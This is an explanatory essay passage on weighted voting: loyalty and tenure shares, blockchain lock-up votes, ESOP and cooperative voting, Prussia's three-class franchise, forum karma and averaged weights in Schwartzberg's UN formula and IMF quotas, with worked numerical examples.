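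CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Tenure-Based Voting Regimes Affect Minority Shareholders* (2025), a summary by the legal scholar Maria Lucia Passador, is more favorable. Across 412 Italian companies from 2013 to 2022, those with loyalty shares had more stable ownership and paid out about 14% less in dividends. However, family companies were the most likely to adopt loyalty shares, and families rarely sell their stakes, so the stability may have existed before the shares did. Keeping more cash in the company can pay for long-term projects, but it can also leave more for a controlling owner to misuse.

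In 2024 Italy raised the maximum to ten votes per share. According to LCA's *Le principali novità introdotte dal Disegno di Legge Capitali* (2024), a share gets its second vote after two years and can then gain another each year, reaching the maximum after ten years. Owners who already have double votes when their company adopts the longer schedule start counting the extra years from that point, according to the text of the law reproduced by LU-VE Group (2026), an Italian manufacturer. If the company adopted it in 2024, they will reach ten votes per share in 2032.

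By the end of 2024, 72 of 196 listed companies had double votes, and eight of those had also adopted the schedule that goes up to ten votes per share, according to the Camera di Commercio delle Marche, a regional chamber of commerce. Belcredi (2025) calculates how small a stake could control a meeting if only the main shareholder has the extra votes.

| Votes per share | Stake needed for a majority | Stake needed for two thirds |
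|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% |

A decree of March 2026 limits how owners can use this power. As Pollastro explains, every share now has just one vote on decisions such as moving the company's legal seat abroad or taking its shares off the Italian exchange. Such decisions could leave small shareholders with an investment very different from the one they bought.

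### What happens when insiders sell

Loyalty votes might still be better than dual-class shares if managers lose control once they sell most of their stake. *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* (Edelman, Jiang and Thomas, 2018) tests this by simulating a contest between a company's managers and a dissident shareholder who owns 10% of the shares. The public owns another 10% and leans towards the managers. The rest belongs to four groups of institutions, divided by whether they are long-term owners and whether they follow a proxy adviser, a firm that tells investors how to vote. Short-term institutions lean against the managers, while long-term ones have no bias of their own. Long-held shares carry either three or ten votes each.

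The managers benefit most when they own many shares and other long-term owners hold few. Suppose the managers have 30% of the shares, long-term institutions have 20%, and the remaining shares carry one vote each. With ten votes per long-held share, the managers' weight is 300 / (300 + 200 + 50), or 54.5%, so they can't lose a majority vote. If the long-term institutions have 40% instead, the managers' weight is only 41.1%.

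The essay concludes that managers stay in control if they keep at least 20% to 30% of the shares, but "control" may be too strong a word at 20%. When managers own 20%, long-term institutions own 40% and the adviser opposes the managers, loyalty votes raise the managers' chance of winning from 27% to between 40% and 44%, so they still lose more often than they win.

If the managers sell down to 3% of the shares and long-term institutions hold 21%, giving ten votes to each long-held share leaves the institutions with about 66% of the votes and the managers with less than 10%. The result then depends on how many of the institutions follow the adviser. If the adviser opposes the managers and its followers own 5% of all shares, ten-vote shares raise the managers' chance of winning from 13% under one share, one vote to 44%. If its followers own 20%, the chance rises from 4% to 7%.

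So the adviser may gain the most when insiders sell, at least in the simulation, which gives long-term institutions all the extra votes they have earned. If most of these institutions never register, as in France and Belgium, the managers keep far more power as they sell shares.

### Votes for a promise to stay

Someone who has held a share for ten years can vote today and sell tomorrow. A lock-up addresses this by preventing voters from selling for a while, so that the result affects them too. Lock-ups are common among blockchain projects, where people vote with digital tokens and software can block sales.

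Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange launched in 2020, lets owners of its token lock it for up to four years. An owner's votes equal the number of locked tokens times the years left on the lock, divided by four. Someone who locks 1,000 tokens for the full term starts with 1,000 votes, has 750 a year later, and has none when the lock ends. The votes therefore shrink the longer the person holds the tokens, which is the opposite of a loyalty share. Owners can keep their full weight only by repeatedly extending the lock.

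On Polkadot, a network that connects blockchains, voters choose how long to lock their tokens each time they vote. Under rules introduced in 2023, a longer lock multiplies the tokens' voting weight by a larger number.

| Lock | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 1 |
| 14 days | 2 |
| 28 days | 3 |
| 56 days | 4 |
| 112 days | 5 |
| 224 days | 6 |

For a lock of L days, the multiplier is 1 + log₂(L/7), so after the first week each doubling of the lock adds one. A person with 100 tokens and the longest lock has as many votes as someone with 600 tokens and a seven-day lock, but has to wait 32 times as long. The lock applies only to voters on the winning side. Losing voters can withdraw their tokens at once, which seems fair, since they didn't vote for the result.

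The Internet Computer, a network that runs software on a blockchain, combines a promise with time already served. Under its 2021 launch rules, an owner chose a notice period of between six months and eight years, and this period began to run down only when the owner decided to leave. With a notice period of d years and an age of t years, counted up to four, each token carried

(1 + d/8) × (1 + t/16) votes

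The longest notice period doubled the votes, and four years of waiting raised that total by a quarter, so 100 tokens could carry up to 250 votes. The rule thus gave much more weight to a commitment to stay than to time already held. Starting to leave reset the time held to zero.

Promising to keep tokens locked up is a better test of commitment than having owned them in the past, because holders have to give something up. But a rich investor can lock up a small part of a fortune for four years, while someone who may need the money for rent can't, however much they care about the project. A lock also gives holders a reason to care about the token's price when the lock ends, though supporting that price may be only part of the group's purpose.

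### Votes for years of membership

Groups rarely let votes keep growing with every year of membership. Much more often, they make newcomers wait for a single full vote, so f(t) in the formula is 0 before a set date and 1 after it.

From 1880, the Familistère de Guise, a French stove-making cooperative founded by Jean-Baptiste Godin, based the right to vote partly on time served. Workers could rise through several ranks, but only the top rank, the associates, sat in the general assembly. An associate normally needed five years of work and residence at the Familistère and had to own 500 francs of its capital. A worker with three years could belong to a middle rank, which brought a larger share of profits than the rank below but no seat in the assembly.

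Political parties use shorter waits. In 2016 the British Labour Party let members vote for its leader only if they had joined at least six months before the party set the rules. This excluded about 130,000 recent members, although they could apply to vote as registered supporters for £25. Some of them sued and won, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling. The rule stopped people from joining just to sway the contest, but it also shut out people who had joined on the understanding that they could vote.

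Ancient Rome gave older citizens more weight without giving anyone extra ballots. In the assembly that elected consuls, citizens voted in groups called centuries, and each century had one vote. Within each wealth class, men aged 46 and over were fewer than younger men but had the same number of centuries, so each older man's vote counted for more. The extra weight depended on a man's age rather than on how long he had been a citizen.

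A vote that grows every year favors founders for a long time. Suppose 100 people start an association and another 100 join ten years later, with one vote for each year of membership. Two years after the second group joins, the founders have 1,200 votes and the newcomers 200, so the founders have 86% of the vote. After 20 years, they still have 60%. If each member's votes stop growing after five years of membership, the founders have 71% two years after the second group joins, and the two groups are equal after five.

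### Experience and newcomers

The usual case for counting time is that long-standing members know the group better and care more about its future. Berger, Solomon and Benjamin (2016) make a version of this argument for companies in *Tenure Voting and the U.S. Public Company*. Between 1960 and 1980 investors kept shares for three to five years on average, but by 2015 the average was about 17 weeks. If owners who plan to sell within months can push managers to raise the share price in ways that harm the company in the long term, giving more votes to owners who stay could help counter that pressure.

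Those averages overstate the problem. Edelman and colleagues found that a small set of very fast traders accounts for much of the rise in trading, while large shareholders have been holding their shares longer since about 2007. Investors who buy and sell within the same day rarely vote.

There is also little evidence that extra votes persuade people to stay. Lynne Dallas and Jordan Barry studied twelve American companies with tenure voting, ten of them family-controlled. Edelman and colleagues report that long-term ownership fell while the rule was in force, and that six of the companies later dropped it. Twelve companies are too few to settle the question, but the French trading figures are consistent with this result. The extra votes seem to go mostly to people who would have stayed anyway.

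The remaining argument is that long-standing members know more, and it is strongest in the first few years. A new partner in a firm may need two years to understand its clients, but probably learns less in the thirtieth year than in the second. Newcomers also know things that long-standing members don't, such as how other firms work, and they often have to live with a decision for longer.

Counting years can also prolong the effects of past exclusion. If a partnership admitted no women until ten years ago, no woman can have more than ten years' worth of votes, while some of the men may have thirty. A short wait for extra votes, or a low cap on them, limits this harm and keeps most of the benefit of experience.

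Spain has another safeguard for listed companies that give double votes after two years. According to Pollastro, once the double-vote rule has been in a company's articles for ten years, the extra votes no longer count when shareholders decide whether to abolish it.

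## What happens when votes follow pay, taxes or work done?

Hardly any organisation weights members' votes by salary. Salaries are often private, they change with every promotion, and the managers who set them would also be setting each member's voting power. Pay more often affects votes indirectly, when people earn shares, points or credits in proportion to pay and then vote with those. Cooperatives have weighted votes by how much business each member does with them, and some governments have weighted votes by how much tax each voter pays.

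### Shares in proportion to pay

American employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) usually allocate shares to employees according to their pay. An ESOP is a retirement plan whose trust owns shares in the employer. Each employee's account records their part of those shares, but a trustee is the legal shareholder.

About two thirds of ESOPs divide shares in proportion to pay, according to *How is stock allocated in an ESOP?*, a guide from the nonprofit National Center for Employee Ownership. An employee who earns 5% of the payroll gets 5% of the shares the plan hands out that year. In 2026, pay above $360,000 doesn't count.

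Many plans buy their shares with a loan, and employees then get them gradually. The trust borrows money, buys a block of shares and keeps them in a suspense account. Each year the employer pays cash into the plan, and the trust uses it to repay part of the loan. This releases some of the shares, which the plan divides among the employees' accounts. Under the main formula in the IRS's *Employee Stock Ownership Plan Listing of Required Modifications and Information Package*, the number released each year is

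shares in the suspense account × this year's payment / (this year's payment + all later payments)

Suppose a company with the same payroll as the five-person firm sets up a plan that borrows to buy 1,000 shares and repays the loan in ten equal annual payments. The first payment releases 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 shares, the second releases 900 × 1/9 = 100, and so on. Ben earns 30% of the payroll, so he gets 30 shares a year. After three years Ana has 45 shares, Ben 90, Cleo 67.5, Dev 60 and Eve 37.5. The other 700 are still in the suspense account.

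Some plans also give points for years of service. According to NCEO's *What alternatives are there to basing ESOP allocations on relative compensation?*, the main restriction is that a highly paid employee can't get more than a division by pay alone would give them. The threshold for "highly paid" is $160,000 in 2026. If a plan counts pay and service equally, a manager with 10% of the payroll and 20% of the total years served would get 15% of the shares. If that manager earns $200,000, the plan has to give the extra 5% to other people. Other plans give everyone the same number of shares, or base the number on how much pay each person gave up when the company cut wages.

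Even without points for service, long-serving employees end up with more shares, because each year's shares add to those already in the account. If the payroll and the number of shares released each year stay the same, someone with ten years in the plan has ten times as many shares as a colleague on the same salary who has been in it for one year.

### When employees can vote those shares

In a public company, employees in an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) can tell the trustee how to vote the shares in their accounts on every question put to shareholders. In a private company, they have this right only on a few major decisions, such as mergers, recapitalisations, liquidation and the sale of substantially all the company's assets. The Internal Revenue Code's *Qualifications for tax credit employee stock ownership plans* lists these decisions, and its voting rules cover ESOPs in general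 despite the title. The list omits the sale of the company's stock, according to NCEO's *What voting rights do ESOP participants have?*, so a buyer can avoid an employee vote by buying the stock instead of the assets.

The trustee normally votes the shares in the suspense account. Suppose the company above receives a merger proposal after three years. Ben and Cleo support it, and the other three oppose it. How the trust casts its 1,000 votes then depends on the method used.

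| How the trust votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Employees direct their 300 shares, and the trustee votes the other 700 for the merger | 857.5 | 142.5 |
| Employees direct their 300 shares, and the trustee votes the other 700 against it | 157.5 | 842.5 |
| The trustee splits the 700 in the same proportion as the employees' 300 | 525 | 475 |
| Each employee has one vote, and the trustee splits all 1,000 in that proportion | 400 | 600 |

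A company's bylaws can require the trustee to vote in the same proportions as the employees. The tax code lets private companies give each employee one vote instead of counting their shares. Ben and Cleo have 52.5% of the pay but are two of the five employees, so counting people instead of shares reverses the result. But if the trustee is free to decide, the employees' votes make no difference in this example.

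When employees send no instructions, the trustee votes their shares too. The IRS, the American tax agency, held for ten years that nobody could vote those shares. It dropped that position in 1995, according to NCEO's *IRS Issues Guidance on Pass-Through Voting in ESOPs* (1995), and the Labor Department held that the trustee had to vote them in the employees' interest.

In private companies the trustee also votes on everything outside the list, including the election of directors, unless the company gives employees more voting rights. A 2025 survey reported in *ESOPs and Corporate Governance* (Becker, Ippensen and colleagues, 2026) found that 19% of trustees took directions on every issue, generally from a committee that oversees the plan, and another 25% did so on everything except the value of the shares. Fully independent trustees nearly always vote as the board recommends.

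Employees of private companies have almost always voted yes on offers to buy the company, but the board and the trustee had already backed each offer. Pay therefore affects who gets the money from an ESOP much more than it affects who runs the company.

### Profit points in partnerships

Partners in a law or accounting firm often hold points that set their share of the profits, and the firm can also count those points as votes. A partner with 40 of the firm's 1,000 points would have 4% of the profits and 4% of the votes. This is about as close as organisations usually come to voting by pay. American and British partnership law gives partners an equal say unless they agree otherwise, but Delaware's default rule for limited liability companies gives members votes in proportion to their share of the profits.

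In a lockstep law firm, partners gain points every year up to a maximum, so a vote by points is also a vote by time served. Suppose a firm has twenty new partners with 20 points each and ten senior partners with 50 each. The senior partners are a third of the partners but have 500 of the 900 points, or 56% of the vote. In firms that award points for bringing in clients, the biggest earners get the most votes instead, and they may not be the best judges of whom to promote. A firm could use points for decisions about money and equal votes for decisions about people.

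### Votes for business done with a cooperative

A cooperative belongs to the people who use it, such as farmers who sell their milk through a shared dairy. Most cooperatives give each member one vote. But a farmer who delivers half the milk has more to lose from a bad decision than one who delivers very little. Some cooperatives therefore give extra votes for patronage, which is the amount of business a member does with the cooperative. Investing more money usually doesn't give a member more votes.

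Spain has changed its rules on weighted voting in cooperatives several times (Vargas Vasserot, 2022, *El voto plural ponderado y el principio cooperativo de gestión democrática*). A 1974 law let cooperatives weight votes by patronage or seniority, and worker cooperatives could also weight them by the importance of a member's job. In 1987 a new law required one member, one vote without exception. The current national law, from 1999, again allows votes by patronage in some kinds of cooperative, but not for individual members of worker cooperatives. Regional laws differ widely, and the European Union has its own rule for cooperatives registered under EU law.

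| Law | Who can have extra votes | Most that one member can have |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, national | Members of farm, service, transport and fishing cooperatives | 5 votes, and a third of the total |
| Andalusia | Members of service cooperatives, including farm ones | 7 votes |
| Aragon | Members of farm and service cooperatives | 10 votes in farm cooperatives, 3 in service ones |
| Extremadura | Members of most kinds, including worker cooperatives that opt in | A third of the total, or a fifth in farming and food |
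| Basque Country | Only members that are cooperatives, companies they control or public bodies | One vote for an ordinary member |
| European Union | Members, if national law allows it | 5 votes, and 30% of the total |

The same limit on votes per member can have very different effects in large and small cooperatives. Suppose one farmer delivers half the milk and 70 small farmers, with one vote each, deliver the rest. With a limit of five votes, the big farmer has 5 of the 75 votes, or 6.7%. If only ten small farmers deliver the other half, the same five votes are a third of the total. Vargas Vasserot prefers to limit a member's percentage of the vote, because in a large cooperative a few extra votes may mean very little.

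The main argument for extra votes is that large producers may leave if small ones keep outvoting them, which could ruin a cooperative that depends on a few members' output. But Reynolds (2000), in *The One Member-One Vote Rule in Cooperatives*, argues that equal votes push boards to seek broad agreement and consider more alternatives, while votes by patronage encourage large members to band together and take over the board. Both effects seem plausible, since having to persuade everyone else may lead a large farmer to a better decision but may also become tiring.

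Most cooperatives keep equal votes even where the law allows unequal ones. Vargas Vasserot attributes this partly to the work of calculating unequal votes. A fruit cooperative has to decide how many kilos earn a vote and whether better fruit earns more, and it needs reliable records before the meeting. Andalusia bases the votes on the last three years of business. *Voting and Representation Systems in Agricultural Cooperatives*, by Reynolds, Gray and Kraenzle, reports a survey of 61 farm cooperatives in the United States that had other cooperatives as members. Of these, 51 used one member, one vote, although members of such cooperatives can differ greatly in size and the case for extra votes should therefore be strong.

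Minnesota Statutes' *Patron Member Voting Based on Patronage* allows patron members of a cooperative an additional vote for a set amount of business. The same chapter lets some cooperatives have investor members as well, and in these, Minnesota Statutes' *Member Voting Rights* counts the patrons' votes as a bloc. If 51% of the patrons' votes favour a motion, all of the patrons' voting power counts in favour.

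### Prussia's three classes of taxpayer

Prussia also counted votes in blocs, and gave more weight to men who paid more tax, when it elected the lower house of its parliament from 1849 to 1918. Officials in each local district ranked the voters, who were men aged 24 and over, by the direct tax they paid. The men at the top of the list who together paid a third of the district's total tax formed the first class. The men who paid the next third formed the second class, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose a third of the district's electors, and the electors then chose the members of parliament.

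The first class was tiny because a few rich men paid a third of the tax. The weight of one vote in each class, shown here for 1849, is the class's share of the electors divided by its share of the voters.

| Class | Share of voters | Share of electors | Weight of a vote (average = 1) | Weight compared with a third-class vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7% | 33.3% | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Second | 12.7% | 33.3% | 2.6 | 6.5 |
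| Third | 82.6% | 33.3% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The proportions hardly changed over the next sixty years. In 1908 the classes still contained about 4%, 14% and 82% of the voters.

On average, these weights are proportional to tax, since each class paid a third of the tax and chose a third of the electors. But the bloc system could give a small minority even more control, because a majority of the first class and a majority of the second could together choose two thirds of the electors. With the 1849 proportions, those two majorities make up only about 8.7% of the voters.

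A man's class also depended on how much tax his neighbours paid. Suppose a district has 100 voters who pay 3,000 marks in total. Four of them pay 250 marks each and form the first class. A factory owner then moves in and pays another 3,000 marks. He pays half of the district's tax, so he becomes the only voter in the first class. The four men drop into the second class, although their own taxes haven't changed. Something like this happened in Essen, which elected its city council by three classes. For some years the head of the Krupp steel company was the only first-class voter and chose a third of the council by himself.

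The system ranked voters only by direct taxes, such as those on income and property. Supporters argued that the men who paid for the state should have more say in running it, but workers also paid taxes on the goods they bought, which gave their votes no extra weight. Otto von Bismarck, then Prussia's prime minister, told parliament in 1867 that no country had ever devised a more absurd or wretched electoral law, though he left it in place.

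In the last election under the system, in 1913, the Social Democrats won more than a quarter of the votes but only 10 of the 443 seats. The three classes were part of the reason, but men also had to declare their vote aloud, sometimes in front of an employer or landlord, and the constituency boundaries favoured the countryside.

Swedish rural municipalities gave votes in proportion to taxable income and property, without dividing voters into classes. In 1871, 54 of these municipalities each had a single voter with more than half of the votes.

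### Reputation that fades in Colony

Shares in an ESOP account build up with every year of work. Colony, a set of programs for running organisations on the Ethereum blockchain, instead measures work by reputation, which shrinks over time. Members earn reputation in proportion to what they are paid in the organisation's own digital tokens. They can spend or sell the tokens, but they can't transfer the reputation.

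Reputation is tied to the team where a member earned it, so a designer may have a lot of weight in decisions about design and little in decisions about engineering. A motion can pass without a vote if nobody objects, which saves time. Anyone who objects has to put up a deposit, and members then vote with weights proportional to their reputation.

Under Colony's published design, reputation halves about every three months. If a member has an amount R and earns nothing more, then after t months they have

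R × 2^(−t/3)

Someone who earns p tokens every month eventually has reputation worth about 4.8p, and half of that comes from the last three payments.

Suppose the five-person firm has used this system for years and everyone's pay has stayed the same, so each person's weight by reputation matches their weight by pay. If Ben then stops working while the others continue, his weight falls from 30% to 17.6% after three months, 9.7% after six and 2.6% after a year.

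Fading reputation stops founders from using their early work to control an organisation for decades. But it also penalises anyone who takes time off. A parent in Ben's position who was away for six months would return with about a third of their old weight. Reputation also shares pay's faults as a measure of work. A programmer with a rare skill may earn several times as much as a colleague who works just as hard, and a volunteer who answers newcomers' questions earns nothing.

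### Karma on two forums

Two forums, LessWrong (on reasoning and artificial intelligence) and the Effective Altruism Forum (on doing good effectively), reward work that readers like rather than paid work. Upvotes on a post or comment raise its author's karma, and downvotes lower it. Users with more karma cast stronger votes. Users can also choose between a normal vote and a strong vote.

The LessWrong guide by jimrandomh and others lists the strength of each vote, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same scale.

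| Karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Voting power rises much more slowly than karma. A user with 100,000 karma has a thousand times as much karma as a user with 100, but their strong vote counts for only a little over four times as much.

Defenders of the system say that people who have written many well-liked posts are usually better judges of other posts. Weighted votes also limit the damage from fake accounts and from crowds of strangers who arrive when a post becomes popular elsewhere. Some users think the voting replaces much of the work moderators would otherwise do, and point out that well-argued posts with unpopular views still do well.

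Critics worry about groupthink, because users who share the forum's main views get more karma and so more power over whose views succeed next. They also doubt that karma measures judgement, since someone can collect a lot of it by commenting often in the usual tone. People who disliked the system may have left, which would make the remaining users seem happier with it than users overall have been.

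Strong votes create another problem because each user decides how often to cast them. If nine users give a comment normal upvotes worth two points each and three others give it strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7, its score is 18 − 24 = −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. A user with 100 karma who always casts strong votes adds three points per vote, which is more than the two points added by a veteran who avoids strong votes because they seem rude.

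Neither side has much evidence beyond impressions. Some users compare the Effective Altruism Forum with a Reddit group on the same subject, where votes are equal and the discussion seems worse to them. But the two sites attract different people, so the comparison is little evidence of the effect of weighting votes.

Several users have suggested that vote strength should stop growing at a modest amount of karma. That would keep most of the protection against fake accounts, which have little or no karma, and would reduce the power of the most established users.

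## How are several weightings averaged into one result?

Ana and Ben's motion passed the firm's count by shares, with 0.85 of the weight, but failed the counts by pay and by years served, with 0.45 in each. The firm could decide by averaging the three results. If the measures are weighted equally, the average is 1.75 / 3, or 58.3%, and the motion passes.

The firm could also average the weights before the vote and then count the ballots once.

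| Member | Weight by shares | Weight by pay | Weight by years | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.35 | 40.0% |
| Ben | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.10 | 18.3% |
| Cleo | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 19.2% |
| Dev | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 15.0% |
| Eve | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 7.5% |

Ana and Ben together have 40.0% + 18.3% = 58.3%, the same as before.

This always works when the weights are fixed and the vote is yes or no. Let wᵢₖ be voter i's normalised weight under measure k, and let vᵢ be 1 if that voter says yes and 0 otherwise. The tally under measure k is

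Tₖ = w₁ₖv₁ + … + wₙₖvₙ

Each measure k has an importance αₖ, and the importances sum to one. With three measures, the average of the tallies is α₁T₁ + α₂T₂ + α₃T₃. Voter i's yes vote contributes α₁wᵢ₁ + α₂wᵢ₂ + α₃wᵢ₃ to this sum, which is the voter's averaged weight. Averaging the tallies therefore gives the same total as averaging each voter's weights first and then counting the votes.

A group can therefore publish one list of weights and hold one count. But choosing the importance of each measure also sets everyone's weight, and can decide the vote. If shares have importance α and the other two measures split the rest, Ana and Ben's motion gets 0.85α + 0.45(1 − α), or 0.45 + 0.40α, so it passes whenever α is more than 1/8.

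### Where the two methods part

The two methods can disagree if the firm divides by the weight cast. Suppose Ana votes yes, Ben and Cleo vote no, and Dev and Eve abstain. Ana gets 0.70 / 0.95 = 73.7% by shares, 0.15 / 0.675 = 22.2% by pay and 0.35 / 0.70 = 50% by years. The average is 48.6%, so the motion fails. But in a single count with averaged weights, Ana gets 0.40 / 0.775 = 51.6%, so the motion passes.

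The abstainers hold a lot of the weight by pay but very little by shares. Averaging the percentages scales each count back up to a full third of the importance. The single count doesn't, so shares end up with about 41%. A group should average the percentages if it wants every measure to keep its stated importance whatever the turnout, or use the single count if it cares more about keeping the ratios between people's votes fixed.

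Ranked ballots cause a different problem. Suppose the firm chooses a director by instant run-off, which repeatedly drops the last-placed candidate and passes that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices until someone has more than half. Ana ranks Fay first, Ben and Dev rank Gil first, and Cleo and Eve rank Hana first.

| Candidate | By shares | By pay | By years | By averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
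| Fay | 70% | 15% | 35% | 40.0% |
| Gil | 20% | 50% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Hana | 10% | 35% | 35% | 26.7% |

Fay wins in the first round when votes are weighted by shares but is eliminated first when they are weighted by pay. Gil is eliminated first when they are weighted by years served, and Hana is eliminated first when the weights are averaged. Three separate run-offs would have no common final round to average, so the firm has to merge the counts before each elimination.

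Multiplying the measures instead of adding them also changes the result. Loyalty shares, for example, multiply a holding by the time held. If the firm multiplied shares, pay and years and then normalised, Ana would have 75.2% of the vote, Cleo 11.5%, Ben 9.2%, Dev 4.1% and Eve nothing. No average could give Ana more than 70%, her highest weight on any one measure. Taking the cube root of each product before normalising cuts Ana to 41.5%, but Eve still has no vote, because a zero on any measure makes the whole product zero. Multiplying may suit a group that thinks only owners should vote, but adding is better for one that thinks pay or service alone can justify a vote.

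### A formula for the United Nations

Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. In 2003 that gave Tuvalu, with about 10,600 people, the same vote as China, with 1.29 billion. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, pointed out that about two thirds of the members, enough to pass a major resolution, could in theory represent only 8% of the world's people. Joseph Schwartzberg, a geographer at the University of Minnesota, proposed this weight for each country instead:

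(P + C + M) / 3

P is the country's percentage of the total population of UN members, C is its percentage of the contributions to the UN's regular budget, and M is its percentage of the membership, which was 0.524% for every country when there were 191 members. Only contributions that a country had paid would count, which would give it a reason to pay on time.

| Country | P | C | M | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
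| United States | 4.672% | 22.000% | 0.524% | 9.065% |
| China | 20.981% | 1.512% | 0.524% | 7.672% |
| Smallest states | About 0 | About 0 | 0.524% | 0.175% |

Japan would have had 7.3%, India 6.0%, Germany 3.8%, France 2.6% and the United Kingdom 2.3%. The United States would have had about 52 times the weight of the smallest states, while the largest population was about 122,000 times the smallest.

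Schwartzberg averaged three measures because each one alone would be unacceptable to somebody. Population alone would give a few populous countries enormous weight, and some of them are not democracies. Budget contributions alone would give more than half the vote to the United States, Japan and Germany. (The Binding Triad, another proposal for the UN, uses the same three measures but makes a resolution win each count separately.)

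A country gains from the formula if the average of P and C is greater than M, since (P + C + M) / 3 is greater than M exactly when (P + C) / 2 is. Only 33 countries would have gained. They had about 79% of the people and paid 92% of the budget. The other 158 countries' share of the votes would have fallen from 83% to 38%, although none could lose more than two thirds of its weight, because M / 3 remains even if P and C are zero.

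To win them over, Schwartzberg paired the new weights with a proposal that the General Assembly make binding decisions in certain fields. Most of its resolutions are only recommendations. He argued that small states would do better with 38% of the votes in an assembly with real authority than with 83% in one without it. But some small states might reasonably prefer the weak assembly, because they can ignore a recommendation they dislike but not a binding decision.

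### Importance and overlap

Other splits would be as easy to defend as giving each measure a third, and they favour different countries. Schwartzberg (2017) noted that poor and populous states are likely to prefer P, states with large economies C, and small states M. The next table keeps his 2003 figures but gives one measure half the importance and the other two a quarter each.

| Importance | United States | China | Smallest states |
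|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 9.1% | 7.7% | 0.17% |
| Population half | 8.0% | 11.0% | 0.13% |
| Contributions half | 12.3% | 6.1% | 0.13% |
| Membership half | 6.9% | 5.9% | 0.26% |

China overtakes the United States when population counts for half. The firm's weights also depend on how much each measure counts. Counting shares for half raises Ana's weight from 40% to 47.5%, while counting pay for half lowers it to 33.8% and moves Ben ahead of Cleo.

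Adding a measure that overlaps with an existing one has much the same effect as giving the existing one more importance. Suppose the firm added dividends received as a fourth measure and gave each measure a quarter of the importance. Dividends are proportional to shares, so shares would in effect have half the importance, though nobody would have proposed that, and Ana would again have 47.5%.

For weighted voting at the UN, Schwartzberg considered several economic measures, including national income and foreign trade, and chose only one, partly because others were harder to calculate. He also noted that the measures were closely correlated. The United States had about 30% of the world's gross national product, so adding gross national product as a fourth measure would have raised the country's weight from 9.1% to 14.3%.

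The choice of economic measure also changes each country's share of the vote. *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, an updated table for 193 members, uses each country's share of world GDP as C instead of its share of the UN budget. This gives Australia 0.73% of the vote, while using its budget share of 2.21% would give it 1.02%. Algeria has 0.48% by GDP but would have only 0.40% by budget share. The UN discounts poorer countries' dues, which saves them money but would reduce their share of the vote under Schwartzberg's original formula. The Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* describes a modified version of his proposal that relies mainly on GDP and population.

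A group can check whether its measures overlap by calculating everyone's weight with and without each one. If two measures rank people in nearly the same order, the group should either drop one or split a single measure's importance between them.

### Quotas at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) averages several economic measures, but uses the result only as a guide when setting each member's quota. The quota sets how much money the member must provide to the fund, affects how much it can borrow, and largely determines its votes. According to the IMF, the quota formula gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness to the world economy 30%, economic variability 15% and international reserves 5%. Openness is based on a country's payments to and from the rest of the world, and variability on how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate.

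The GDP figure is itself a weighted average, with GDP at market exchange rates counting for 60% and GDP adjusted for differences in prices counting for 40%. A country with 10% of world GDP by the first method and 20% by the second would have a blended share of 14%. The price adjustment helps poorer countries, where a dollar usually buys more. In the formula as a whole, market GDP has a weight of 30% and price-adjusted GDP has a weight of 20%.

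The measures overlap heavily. Openness depends on the total money crossing a country's borders, not on that total as a fraction of its economy, so a large economy tends to score well on both GDP and openness.

After averaging, the IMF compresses the results by raising each one to the power 0.95 and rescaling them to sum to one. If one country's average is 100 times another's, its calculated quota is only about 79 times as large. Compressing each measure before averaging would give different quotas.

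Actual quotas are negotiated and can differ a good deal from the formula's results. Turning quotas into votes involves one more average. Until 2011 each member had 250 basic votes, plus one for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, as Beijing Review (2010) explained. Quotas grew over the decades while the 250 stayed fixed, so basic votes shrank from about 11% of the total to about 2%. This is the problem with adding raw amounts, since growth in quotas made equality between members less important without anyone having to vote for that change.

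Basic votes are now a fixed 5.502% of the total, divided equally. If a member has a fraction q of all quotas and there are n members, its weight is

0.05502 / n + 0.94498q

The IMF averages two counts: basic votes, which are equal for every country, with a weight of about 5.5%, and votes by quota, with a weight of about 94.5%. The United States has about 17.4% of the quotas and so about 16.5% of the votes. In a joint position, 134 developing countries asked for basic votes to return to 11% of the total, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026). By the same formula, that would cut the United States to about 15.5% and nearly double the share of the smallest members, from about 0.03% each to 0.06%. It would do little for China or India, since only members with below-average quotas gain from basic votes.

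Larger changes would have to come from the quotas. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% quota increase for every member, which would give the fund more permanent money but leave each member's normalised weight unchanged. Context.ph reported that many members would have supported shifting the shares as well. The governors asked for options, including a new formula, by June 2025.

Members still had not agreed on a new formula in April 2026, when the IMF set out the Diriyah Guiding Principles for future talks. The document notes disagreement over whether the current formula, from 2008, still meets its own principles. The IMF had modelled versions without economic variability as early as 2015, but that measure still has a 15% weight in the formula.

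Even the equal increase has stalled. The United States had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. In May the IMF published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), on giving members more time. In September, finance ministers and central bankers from the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, again called for a stronger voice for emerging economies, according to Al-Monitor's *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

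In a statement published by the IMF (2025), a committee called for shares that better reflect countries' positions in the world economy while protecting the shares of the poorest members. Agreement is hard because shares always sum to one. If fast-growing countries gain and the poorest lose nothing, the remaining members bear the whole loss, and many of them are rich countries with a lot of votes.

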